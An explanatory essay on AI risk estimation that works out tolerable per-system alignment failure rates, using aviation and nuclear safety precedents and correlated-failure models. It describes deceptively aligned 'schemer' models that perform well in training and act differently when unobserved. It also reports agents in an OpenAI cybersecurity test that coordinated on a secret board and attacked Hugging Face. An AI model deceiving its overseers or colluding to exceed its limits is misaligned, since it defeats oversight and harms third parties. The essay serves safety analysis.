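# What failure rate per AI system is tolerable when many advanced systems are trained

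## What counts as a system, a failure and a failure rate

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend. An alignment method is whatever a developer does in training to achieve this, and current methods are imperfect. A method's tolerable failure rate is the highest rate at which it can produce dangerous systems while the overall chance of catastrophe stays below some accepted limit. Engineers who build flight controls or nuclear reactor shutdown systems have long had to work out similar limits on failure.

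Suppose developers use a method that succeeds 99% of the time to train 100 advanced systems, each with an independent 1% chance of going wrong. The chance that all 100 come out well is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 63%. If a single bad system were enough to cause a catastrophe, and the accepted limit on the chance of catastrophe were 1%, the risk would be about 63 times the limit. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as one system, what counts as going wrong, and whether the chances are independent.

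### Systems and instances

A *system* is one separately trained model, and an *instance* is one running copy of it. A developer trains a system once and may then run many thousands of instances, all with the same weights (the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds).

Lawyers find it hard to count AI systems. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, after which the FBI comes to the door. Is that one AI agent or eighteen? They argue that neither the model nor the instance is a reliable unit for assigning liability, because copies may share goals or have competing ones. Counting is easier for a failure rate, because each training run is one chance of failure, so eighteen copies of one model count once. If training produced a flaw, every copy has it, even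 if some copies never show it.

A count of failures should probably treat a heavily retrained variant of a model as a new system, though one closely related to its parent, because further training can change what the model is disposed to do. The research group Epoch AI counts only new training runs, which is sensible for tracking computing power but less so for counting failures. Under its rule, DeepSeek-R1 does not count separately from DeepSeek-V3, because its developer made R1 by training V3 further.

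Even on the narrow count, 100 is a realistic number. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its conservative and aggressive figures for 2030 are 61 and 528. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 released models above the same threshold by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. If only models near the frontier could cause a catastrophe, the relevant count grows more slowly. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, and at that pace it would take six or seven years to reach 100.

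### What counts as a failure

A *failure* is a system that comes out of training disposed to act against its developers' intentions in a way that could cause catastrophe. The definition is deliberately narrow and excludes nearly all the mistakes that language models routinely make.

The talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes a behavior that does not count as a failure here. A model that has often seen people make the same programming error reproduces it, even though in some sense it knows how to write the function correctly. The speaker considers this a form of dishonesty but sets it aside. The speaker is worried about a model that has aims of its own and performs well in training so that it can get through with those aims intact. Researchers call such a model deceptively aligned, or a schemer. A schemer with the means to do great harm is the clearest case of a failure.

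Safety engineers make a similar distinction. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) call a program "perfect" if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. For an aircraft, a critical failure means something like "inability to continue safe flight and landing". They avoid the word "correct" because correctness means meeting detailed requirements, and a program can miss some of those without endangering anyone.

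A well-meaning system might cause a catastrophe by accident. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* calls a behaviour catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world, such as an AI engineering assistant proposing a doomsday device. It argues that a benign assistant would hardly ever do this by chance, because catastrophic actions are complicated. If that is right, the number of failures is close to the number of systems that would cause a catastrophe deliberately. The argument is convincing for doomsday devices but weaker for a system that runs a power grid, where one careless command might be enough.

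A failure may not lead to a catastrophe, because the developer may catch it or the system may be too weak to do lasting damage on its own. Some catastrophes also involve no failure in this sense, for instance when an obedient system follows a malicious owner's instructions, and the risk of those needs a separate estimate.

### Three rates that are easy to confuse

The *per-system failure rate*, $p$, is the probability that a system trained with a given method is a failure. It is a property of the method, not of any particular model, which is why *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (Kalai, 2025) proposes testing training processes.

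Littlewood and Rushby define the same quantity for ordinary software. They treat the program that a team writes as a random draw from all possible programs, with odds that depend on the problem and the development process. The probability that the process yields an imperfect program is the fraction of imperfect programs over many imagined draws. They distinguish this from the probability that a given program fails on a given demand, which is an occasion when it has to act. Their motivating case was the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the UK, where both kinds of probability had a use. The main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that it was flawless, so the requirement was that it fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The backup was hard-wired and far simpler, so it might have made sense to state a probability that it had no design faults.

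Researchers can get a rough idea of a per-system failure rate by repeating a training run and changing only the random seed, which determines the run's random choices. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compares several ways of keeping misbehaviour that a model learns on one task from spreading to other situations. The protection held in every run with one set of training documents, but at least one run failed with every other set and with a rival technique called inoculation prompting. The curves averaged over runs hide many of these differences, including how widely the onset of the misbehaviour varied. A handful of runs on a narrow task can't give a precise estimate of $p$ for an advanced system, but they are the right kind of evidence because each run gives a separate result.

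The rate per instance is the share of running copies that misbehave. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a hard cybersecurity test in 2026. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. So more than half of the agents on the board took part, and a few percent at most of all the agents in the test. Neither fraction is an estimate of $p$. If the agents were all copies of one model, the number of systems was one, and the difference between an agent that attacked and one that did not may have been little more than whether it came across the board. Reading "3% of agents attacked" as "97 of the next 100 systems will be safe" would be a bad mistake. (Whether that model was itself a failure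 is arguable. The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions and the result was no catastrophe, but the definition turns on what the same disposition *could* do.)

The rate per action is the easiest of the three to measure and the most misleading. Suppose the engineering assistant behaves well in every situation except one, which comes up once in a billion requests and in which it does something catastrophic. The system is a failure from the day it leaves training, but its failure rate per action is only one in a billion. A team that tests it on a million requests has about a one in a thousand chance of seeing anything wrong. If its instances together handle ten million requests a day, the situation comes up about every hundred days.

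Averaging the failure rate per action over many systems makes it even less informative, because two training methods can have the same average but very different shares of failed systems. If one method produces 100 assistants like that one, the rate per action is one in a billion and the per-system failure rate is 100%. Another method might produce 99 harmless assistants and one that does harm on one request in ten million. If all the assistants are equally busy, the average rate per action is again one in a billion, but the per-system failure rate is 1%.

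Both examples assume that requests in testing resemble requests in use. The Alignment Research Center points out that a deceptively aligned system might avoid catastrophic actions whenever it suspects it is in training, and look for chances to take them once they would do real harm. Testers could then observe a failure rate per action close to zero for the systems that matter most.

### Two readings of "a 10% chance of alignment"

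Even with the right rate in hand, a single percentage can describe two very different situations. A question on the forum LessWrong brought this out. In *Sufficiently many Godzillas as an alignment strategy*, the user 142857 supposed that artificial general intelligences (AGIs, systems with broadly human-level ability or better) sometimes come out aligned without special effort. If so, perhaps it would be safer to create many at once. The aligned ones would all pull in the same direction, while the unaligned ones pursued unrelated goals, and so the aligned might win. The post asked readers to rank four scenarios, with all the AGIs about equally capable:

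- A: one AGI, with a 10% chance of being aligned
- B: 1 aligned AGI and 9 unaligned
- C: 10 aligned and 90 unaligned
- D: 1,000 aligned and 9,000 unaligned

One commenter objected to the step from scenario A to the others. The commenter wrote that when people give alignment a 10% chance, many of them mean a 10% chance that all AIs will be aligned and a 90% chance that none will, rather than that one AI in ten will be. The 10% then expresses uncertainty about whether alignment happens by default. On that view, scenarios B, C and D never arise, and building more AGIs does not increase safety.

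The probability that every system is aligned depends heavily on whether the systems' chances are independent. If ten systems each have an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the probability that all ten are aligned is one in ten billion. If the method works for all of them or for none, the probability is 10%.

(Other commenters took the scenarios at face value and disliked them anyway. One put humanity's chances at almost 10% in A and about zero in the others, and cited John Wentworth's post *Godzilla Strategies*, which objects to plans that rely mainly on one AI to save people from another. Another feared that a war between AIs could be worse than a single unaligned one. Those are disagreements about how many failed systems the world can withstand, which is a separate matter from how many there will be.)

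Littlewood and Rushby distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory* uncertainty is uncertainty in the world, like how a coin with known odds will land. *Epistemic* uncertainty is uncertainty about the world, like not knowing whether the coin is fair. More tosses reduce only the epistemic kind. "One in ten comes out aligned" is a claim about the coin's odds, whereas "There is a 10% chance that it works" is a claim about which of two coins developers have, one that always lands heads or one that always lands tails.

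Which reading is closer to the truth depends partly on how training behaves. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes two possibilities. Under high path dependence, training runs that start from the same recipe can produce very different models, which favours the "one in ten" reading. For example, when researchers repeatedly fine-tuned the language model BERT on the same data, they got versions that generalised quite differently. Under low path dependence, similar runs converge on essentially the same simple solution, which favours "all or none". The speaker leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both plausible, with a continuum between them. The midtraining experiments, in which the same recipe held under some seeds and failed under others, are some evidence for high path dependence, at least for small differences in training and narrow tasks.

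The readings give very different answers for the method that works 99% of the time when it is used on 100 systems. The table also includes a mixed case, in which assessors think the method is equally likely to never fail or to have an independent 2% chance of failing on each system.

| What "1% failure" means | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure | Chance that all 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
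| Each system fails independently | 1 | 63% | practically zero |
| Even odds of a 0% or a 2% rate | 1 | 43% | practically zero |
| The method fails for all or for none | 1 | 1% | 1% |

The per-system failure rate is 1% in every row. If one failure is enough for catastrophe, the all-or-none method just meets a 1% limit on the risk of catastrophe, and the independent method far exceeds it. But when the all-or-none method fails, all 100 systems fail at once, and a world that could cope with one or two failures might not cope with 100.

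### The order of the calculation

These steps give the tolerable rate, and each one changes the result of the previous step. The running example uses 100 systems and a limit of 1%.

1. Choose the total risk limit $R$, the highest accepted probability of catastrophe from all the systems together, and the number of systems $N$ that it has to cover. Divide the limit among the systems as if they failed independently and one failure were enough.
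2. Adjust for correlated failures, using the shared fraction $\beta$: the part of the per-system failure rate that comes from causes striking every system at once. Then look at the evidence on how large $\beta$ is for real AI systems.
3. Replace "one failure is enough" with a critical number $k$, the smallest number of failed systems that suffices for catastrophe.
4. Allow for failures that checks catch before they do serious harm.
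5. Compare the resulting rate with what anyone could demonstrate, first from the record of systems already trained and then from close study of a single model.
6. Where the evidence cannot reach the required rate, decide what to do instead.

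## Choosing a total risk limit and dividing it among systems

Hardly anyone has put a number on the acceptable chance of an AI catastrophe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has done so by comparison with nuclear power. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) quotes him as saying that if one chance in ten million per year is acceptable for a reactor meltdown, then the acceptable chance of human extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. A podcast summary by Shortform (2025) gives the figure as one in 100 million and specifies that it is per year.

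Both steps of this argument are shaky. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor-year for damage to a reactor core, according to its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. That is a thousand times looser than Russell's starting point. He also treats extinction as only 10 to 100 times less acceptable than a meltdown, which seems far too little when a meltdown might kill nobody and extinction would kill eight billion people. Correcting these two steps would move his range in opposite directions, so it could be too strict or too lax.

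Russell added that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow", which implies a current risk of about 0.1% a year. The same article gives higher estimates from some heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the probability that AI will cause catastrophic harm to humanity at 25%, Elon Musk at 20% and Sundar Pichai of Google at 10%. Even Pichai's 10%, spread over ten years, comes to about 1% a year, or one million to ten million times Russell's limit.

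The running example's 1% limit, spread over a decade, is also about 0.1% a year. A method that just met it would be 100,000 to a million times too dangerous by Russell's standard. The 1% is a round number for working through the arithmetic, and nobody has shown that it is acceptable.

### What governments and companies have set instead

Russell has asked governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", NDTV reported. Most existing thresholds are instead defined by what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls these capability thresholds. An example would be a rule that a company adds safeguards once its model can give real help to someone making a biological weapon. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies committed to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but the wording let them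 use capability thresholds. Only a risk threshold, which states how likely a harm of a given size may be, can supply a value for $R$.

Koessler and colleagues found no company with a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. They think companies should have one, but shouldn't base decisions on it alone yet, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. Instead, a company would use its risk limit to set a capability threshold. It would map how a capability could lead to harm, then set the threshold at the level of capability where the risk would pass the limit. Testers can check for that level much more easily than they can measure the risk itself.

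Progress on this has been slow. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, report that companies' capability thresholds still differ substantially, and warn that without a common minimum there could be a race to the bottom. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) reviewed attempts to model AI risk and found them fragmented among capability benchmarks, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and partial numerical studies. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, are working on part of the problem with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that link the probabilities of many events. The 166 experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally held that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, but it remained unclear what the thresholds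 should be.

Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators had set their risk limits by copying another industry, and that many had ended up with the same limit on the risk to any one person, a one in a million chance of death per year. Limits on accidents that kill many people at once vary much more. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and the country.

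These precedents imply very different limits on extinction risk. An extinction risk of one in a million per year exposes each person to the same yearly risk of death, so it just passes the test for individuals. If we instead start from the looser end of the range for 1,000 deaths and reduce the allowed probability in proportion to the increase in deaths, the limit for eight billion deaths is about one in eight trillion per year. That is eight million times stricter, and Russell's range lies between the two limits.

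### Fixed limits and the cost of waiting

The forum post *Upper bounds on tolerable risk* collects safety limits for aircraft, reactors, dams and buildings, and argues for a strict limit on AI risk whatever the benefits. Its author thinks we should tolerate a considerably lower risk of extinction than of a skyscraper collapsing, because everyone's life is at stake and there is no second chance. The author adds that humanity faces no looming existential threat that only superintelligence could avert.

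The argument depends heavily on that last claim, which someone who thinks waiting is dangerous will reject. Suppose that training advanced systems now carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, and that five more years of safety research would cut this to 1%. Waiting then removes 4 percentage points of risk, so it is a mistake only if the world meanwhile runs more than about a 0.8% yearly risk of some other catastrophe that advanced AI would have prevented. The risk from asteroids and volcanoes is far lower than that. On a pessimistic view, the risk from engineered pandemics or nuclear war might be high enough, but it would count against waiting only if AI reduced it, and AI could just as well increase it.

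A better argument for haste is that people are already dying of other causes. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. If advanced AI would soon prevent most of those deaths (a very generous assumption), then each year of delay would lead to about as many deaths as a 0.7% chance of extinction. A five-year delay would be equivalent to a 3.7 percentage point increase in extinction risk, which is nearly the whole 4 points gained by waiting. But this comparison counts only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent all future generations, and anyone who gives great weight to them will find the case for waiting overwhelming. So the dispute is partly about facts, such as how much five years of research would help, and partly about how much future people matter.

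Koessler and colleagues are more open to trade-offs than the forum post. They suggest that properly weighing costs against benefits may be necessary because AI's benefits may have no parallel in other industries. They also show that this would be hard. Shipping regulators, one of the few groups to have tried, used aviation to work out how much benefit should outweigh one death, and measured benefit by company revenue. Revenue would miss much of the value of an AI system that made basic scientific discoveries.

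Nuclear regulators had the same argument in the 1980s. In 1982 the NRC proposed numerical limits on risk and a cost-benefit test, which counted a further reduction in risk as worth making if it cost less than $1,000 per person-rem averted (a person-rem is a unit of radiation dose summed over a population). A year later it restricted the test mainly to plants that missed the limits. Its advisory committee still had "considerable concern" that cost-benefit analysis would become a major factor in safety decisions, if not the main one. The final policy of 1986 kept limits on the risk of death and left out the $1,000 test, though the NRC kept using cost-benefit analysis to decide on improvements beyond what adequate protection requires.

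Many industries now combine the two approaches. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, operators must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. A similar rule would probably suit AI, with $R$ as the ceiling. Developers who met it would still have to reduce risk further where they could do so cheaply.

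Fixing the limit in advance also has a practical benefit. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company with a finished model has a strong incentive to decide that its risk is acceptable. A fixed limit removes that temptation but tempts the company to produce a low estimate of the risk instead. They also describe a problem with companies measuring only the risk they add to what competitors are already doing. Each can then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

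### Dividing the limit

Suppose that $N$ systems each have a probability $p$ of being a failure, that their chances are independent, and that one failure is enough for catastrophe. Each system avoids failure with probability $1 - p$, so all of them avoid it with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of at least one failure has to stay within the total risk limit:

$$1 - (1 - p)^N \le R$$

Solving for $p$ gives the tolerable per-system failure rate:

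$$p \le 1 - (1 - R)^{1/N}$$

When $R$ is small, the right-hand side is very close to $R/N$, because $(1-p)^N$ is roughly $1 - Np$ when $Np$ is small. With 100 systems and a limit of 1%, the exact formula gives 1 in 9,950 and the approximation gives 1 in 10,000. The method from the opening example, which succeeds 99% of the time, would have to succeed 99.99% of the time, so its failure rate would have to fall by a factor of 100.

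The approximation $R/N$ is conservative. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, so if each of $N$ systems fails with probability $R/N$, the chance that any of them fails cannot exceed the limit $R$. This holds even when failures are correlated, although $R/N$ may then be stricter than necessary.

The exact formula gives these tolerable rates:

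| Total risk limit | 10 systems | 100 systems | 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 95 | 1 in 950 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 1% | 1 in 995 | 1 in 9,950 | 1 in 99,500 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |

A method that works 99% of the time is good enough only in the top left corner of the table, where developers train ten systems and accept a one in ten chance of catastrophe. Russell's limits are far lower than any in the table. If developers trained 15 dangerous systems a year and the limit was one in 100 million per year, each system could have at most a 1 in 1.5 billion chance of failing.

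The shares need not be equal, as long as they add up to no more than $R$. Suppose that 15 of the 100 systems are at the frontier and the other 85 are weaker and easier to make safe. A regulator could give 90% of the limit to the 15, which allows each of them a failure rate of about 1 in 1,700. Each of the other 85 could then have a failure rate of at most 1 in 85,000. This division is a good choice only if the weaker systems really are that safe, and not just assumed to be.

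Everyone also needs to draw on the same total. If five companies each allow themselves a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance is close to 5%. The American regulator of rocket launches has added up risks more carefully. According to Koessler and colleagues, its rules once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. When the regulator replaced these with a single limit, it chose 100 in a million, about the sum of the three. No comparable body adds up the risks that AI companies take, so nobody could currently enforce a division of $R$ even if everyone agreed on its size.

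### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

Aircraft designers try to keep the probability of each catastrophic "failure condition", such as the loss of all flight controls, below one in a billion per flight hour. This limit came from a few rough assumptions. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces it to the certification of Concorde.

In the 1960s, British regulators put the chance of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that 10% of these accidents came from hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems, so such hazards should cause fewer than one severe accident per ten million hours. In principle, a manufacturer would then have analysed every hazard and shown that all of them together stayed below that rate. The regulators found this onerous and somewhat impractical. They assumed instead that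 an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

$$10^{-6} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

The last step applies the formula $R/N$, with a total risk $R$ of one in ten million and $N = 100$. The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982, and its probability values are still those derived for Concorde.

The regulators based their total on the accident rate of the time, but AI has no equivalent rate to start from. They then gave the aircraft's systems only a tenth of the total. The same step applies to AI, because people can also cause catastrophes with obedient AI systems. If a limit of 1% has to cover both misuse and failures, and failures get half of it, the tolerable rate in the running example falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. The aviation total also depends on the assumption that an aircraft has 100 failure conditions.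 An aircraft with 300, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the intended accident rate.

The FAA doesn't rely on the number alone. A failure condition that meets it can still be unacceptable if experience shows that it can occur, and the values are not the agency's accident-rate goals. More importantly, the one in a billion doesn't apply to single faults. Under the fail-safe principle behind the rules, no single fault should be able to bring down the aircraft, however improbable it is. The calculation for AI starts by assuming that one failed system is enough for catastrophe, which is exactly the kind of design that aviation rules out. (Whether the world really is that fragile is a question for later.)

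### Limits per reactor and the size of the fleet

Nuclear regulators state their limits per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The NRC's figure of one in 10,000 for core damage carries less authority than people often assume. It appeared in draft policies in 1982 and 1983, but the Commission left it out of the final policy in 1986. In 1990 the Commission called it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" and said that such objectives were not to become requirements themselves.

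A limit per reactor does not limit the total number of accidents, because that also depends on the number of reactors. If every reactor is at the benchmark, 100 reactors have an average of one core-damage accident per century. With 400 reactors, roughly the number in the world, there is one every 25 years on average. If the world tripled its fleet, there would be one about every eight years, even though each reactor would be as safe as before.

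Some of the early proposals for reactor limits started from a total for the whole fleet and divided it, as the formula for AI does. In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, suggested one in 10,000 per reactor-year because it wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island, the partial meltdown in Pennsylvania in 1979, to happen only once in several decades across the expected population of reactors. The limit achieves this for a fleet of two or three hundred. The company General Atomic tied the same figure to events with an even chance of happening at some point in the projected lifetime of the American nuclear program, which implies a total of about 7,000 reactor-years.

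The number can easily stay in use without that reasoning. The 1986 policy also aimed for "reasonable assurance" that no severe core-damage accident would occur at any US plant. But at a core-damage rate of one in 10,000 per reactor-year, 100 reactors running for 40 years have about a 33% chance of at least one such accident. The nuclear industry can tolerate this mismatch because core damage is rarely a disaster for the public. Reactors have containment buildings, and the NRC's guideline for a large release of radioactivity was a hundred times stricter, at one in a million per reactor-year. For an AI catastrophe with no recovery, the total risk across all systems is what matters, and a limit per system is useful only as a way to keep that total within its limit.

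### How many systems to count

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 floating-point operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning found about 30 public models above 10^25 and only two above 10^26. xAI's Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26, in February 2025. If the projection of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 is right, about as many models now exceed that threshold as exceeded 10^25 in April 2025.

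Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP will have been released by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. They assume that total AI computing power grows about fourfold a year. They allocate 40% of it, and later 30%, to training models for release, and divide this share among large and small models in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. On these assumptions, the number of models above any fixed threshold grows faster every year.

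Combining these forecasts with the ones already given for 10^26 shows what each count would require under a total limit of 1%:

| What is counted | Number of systems | Tolerable failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Released models above 10^26 by the end of 2028 | 81 (45–148) | 1 in 8,100 |
| Released models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 1 in 16,500 |
| Notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2030 | over 200 | below 1 in 20,000 |
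| Ten years of models within a factor of ten of the largest | about 150 | 1 in 15,000 |

The last row assumes that the forecast of 14 to 16 such models a year holds after 2028, which is a guess. Still, all four rows are within a factor of three of each other, while disagreements about $R$ can reach a factor of a million. Arguments about the tolerable failure rate are therefore nearly always about the limit rather than the number of models.

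These counts are all probably too low for this purpose. They cover released or publicly known models, but a model that a company uses only internally can also fail, and it may have more access to the company's computers than a released one. Kumar and Manning note that they also leave out companies that modify other companies' models. A fixed compute threshold misses more models over time, because better training methods let developers reach the same capabilities with less computing power.

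Fine-tuned variants could raise $N$ the most. If developers heavily retrain each of 100 base models in ten ways, there are 1,100 systems, and each system's equal share of a 1% limit would be about 1 in 110,000. That is too strict if most variants inherit a sound disposition from the base model. It makes more sense to count only the chance that a variant's own retraining turns a sound model into a failure. Half of the limit could go to the base models, at 1 in 20,000 each, and half to the retraining steps, at 1 in 200,000 each. A light adjustment to a model's tone might easily meet the retraining limit, but long reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) on new kinds of tasks might not, and should probably count as a full training run.

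Each new version of a model also counts as another system, even if it replaces the last one and the number in use stays the same. Retiring the old version helps only if it has not already done something irreversible.

### A limit per year and a limit for all time

Koessler and colleagues note that a risk limit should be stricter when it covers a shorter period, because a shorter period contains less of the overall risk. For example, the design standard for American highway bridges allows about a 1 in 4,300 chance of failure over a bridge's lifetime, based on figures in *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*. Over a typical 75-year life, that is about 1 in 320,000 per year.

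A yearly limit on the risk of catastrophe lets the total risk grow over time. At 1% per year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10% over ten years and 63% over a century. This may be tolerable for accidents that a society can recover from and learn from. A yearly limit makes little sense for extinction, because what matters is whether it ever happens.

A limit on total risk over all time is much harder to meet, because no fixed failure rate can satisfy it if developers never stop training new systems. At 1 in 10,000 per system, the chance of at least one failure reaches 1% after 100 systems, 10% after about 1,050 and 63% after 10,000. The failure rate has to keep falling fast enough that the risks from all future systems add up to a total within the limit.

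One way to do this is to spend half of the limit in the first year, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third and so on. Suppose that developers train ten systems in the first year and that the number doubles every year:

| Year | Systems trained that year | Tolerable rate, 1% per year | Tolerable rate, 1% for all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 5 | 160 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 512,000 |
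| 10 | 5,120 | 1 in 512,000 | 1 in 524 million |

The two limits differ by a factor of two in the first year but by a factor of about 1,000 in the tenth. Annual doubling for ten years is an extreme case. If developers trained a steady 15 systems a year, the yearly limit would allow a constant failure rate of 1 in 1,500, while the all-time limit would still require the rate to halve every year. Other ways of spreading the all-time limit would be less strict at first, but they would all have to allow less and less risk in later years.

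The running example avoids the problem by covering only the first 100 systems. That is reasonable if something will have changed by then, for instance if developers have found a far more reliable method for later systems. If nothing has changed, the 101st system is as dangerous as the 100th, but the total limit doesn't include its risk.

A yearly risk limit also requires deciding which year each risk counts toward. Harm normally counts toward the year when it happens, but Koessler and colleagues warn that a twelve-month window would miss an attacker who needs several years to build a biological weapon. A failed system might similarly behave well for years before it causes harm. Counting a system's whole risk in the year it finishes training avoids this problem, because developers would have to account for the risk while they can still decide not to use the system.

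## Adjusting the limit for failures that share a cause

The limit of 1 in 10,000 per system treats the failures of the 100 systems as independent, which they probably won't be. If developers train all 100 with the same method or on shared data, a flaw in either could affect every system. The formula $R/N$ is still safe in that case, but it doesn't show how many systems would fail together.

### The beta-factor model

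Engineers ran into this problem with backup equipment. Suppose a reactor has three cooling pumps, any one of which is enough, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of not starting when needed. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. But one technician may have serviced all three with the wrong grease. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from causes like this, which disable all the pumps at once, the chance of losing all three is about 1 in 10,000, which is 100,000 times higher.

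The *beta-factor model* captures this with one extra number, the shared fraction $\beta$. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the agency's risk analysts, splits the failure probability of each component into an individual part and a shared part:

$$p = (1-\beta)p + \beta p$$

For AI systems, the model works in two steps. A single draw decides whether the shared cause strikes, which has probability $\beta p$. If it does, every system fails. If it doesn't, each system fails independently with probability $(1-\beta)p$. The chance that none of $N$ systems fails is therefore

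$$(1-\beta p)\,\bigl(1-(1-\beta)p\bigr)^N$$

If the method works 99% of the time and $\beta$ is 10% (a value chosen only for illustration), the shared part of the failure rate is 0.1% and the individual part is 0.9%. The chance that none of the 100 systems fails is $0.999 \times 0.991^{100} \approx 0.40$, so the chance of at least one failure is about 60%, down from 63% with independent failures.

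The chance of ten or more failures changes far more, from about 8 in 100 million with independent failures to about 1 in 1,000 with the shared cause. This is because individual causes almost never produce ten failures, while the shared cause produces 100 whenever it occurs.

| Shared fraction | At least one failure | Five or more | Ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 0.34% | 8 in 100 million |
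| 10% | 60% | 0.32% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 40% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In every row, the expected number of failures is about one. Correlation only bunches the failures together, which makes both zero failures and a great many failures more likely. At 100% correlation, either no system fails or all of them do.

If one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, a modest amount of correlation slightly raises the tolerable failure rate. A shared fraction of 10% would raise it from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 9,000. But correlation greatly increases the risk when a catastrophe takes many failures. Even a shared fraction of 0.01% would make ten or more failures about 14 times as likely as they would be if failures were independent. With a shared fraction of 10%, correlation lowers the risk if a catastrophe takes five failures or fewer and raises it if it takes more.

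These comparisons hold $p$ at 1%, which makes correlation look better than it usually is. If a developer estimates $p$ by listing what could go wrong in a single training run and then notices a possible shared cause, that cause is normally an extra risk, which raises both $p$ and the chance of at least one failure.

The beta-factor model is also crude, because a real shared cause might ruin 30 of 100 systems and leave the rest unaffected. According to the NRC, American plants have mostly replaced it with models that allow for partial failures. The agency's analysts use "alpha factors", which are the shares of past failure events that involved exactly one component of a group, exactly two, and so on. They can calculate these directly from operating records. Nobody has such records for AI failures, and the handbook still recommends the beta-factor model when data are scarce.

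Reactor records show that components are more likely to fail together when they have more in common. Analysts look for similar operating conditions and environments, a shared design or manufacturer, and shared maintenance. Components with different designs can still fail together. At the Sequoyah plant, electric motors drove some backup pumps and steam turbines drove others, and in 1998 both kinds failed because of their packing, a seal around the shaft. But the NRC found that only about 10% of 341 common-cause events between 1989 and 2021 involved similar components in different reactor units, and its analysts now multiply their usual estimates by 0.1 for failures shared between units. The right $\beta$ for two AI systems might similarly depend on whether one company trained both.

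### Why separately built systems fail on the same cases

The beta-factor model doesn't explain where the shared fraction comes from. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) offers an explanation for computer programs. The paper is about *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. This works well only if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

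Imagine everyone who might have written the program. For each input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of them whose program would fail on it, which measures the input's difficulty. The average difficulty over all inputs is $p$, the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input.

Now pick two programs that different people wrote without consulting each other. On any particular input, the chance that both fail is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

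$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = p^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

Independence would give just $p^2$. A variance is never negative, so the two programs fail together at least as often as independence implies, and exactly as often only if every input is equally difficult. If some inputs are harder than others, the programs fail together more often than that, even if the programmers don't copy from each other or make the same mistake.

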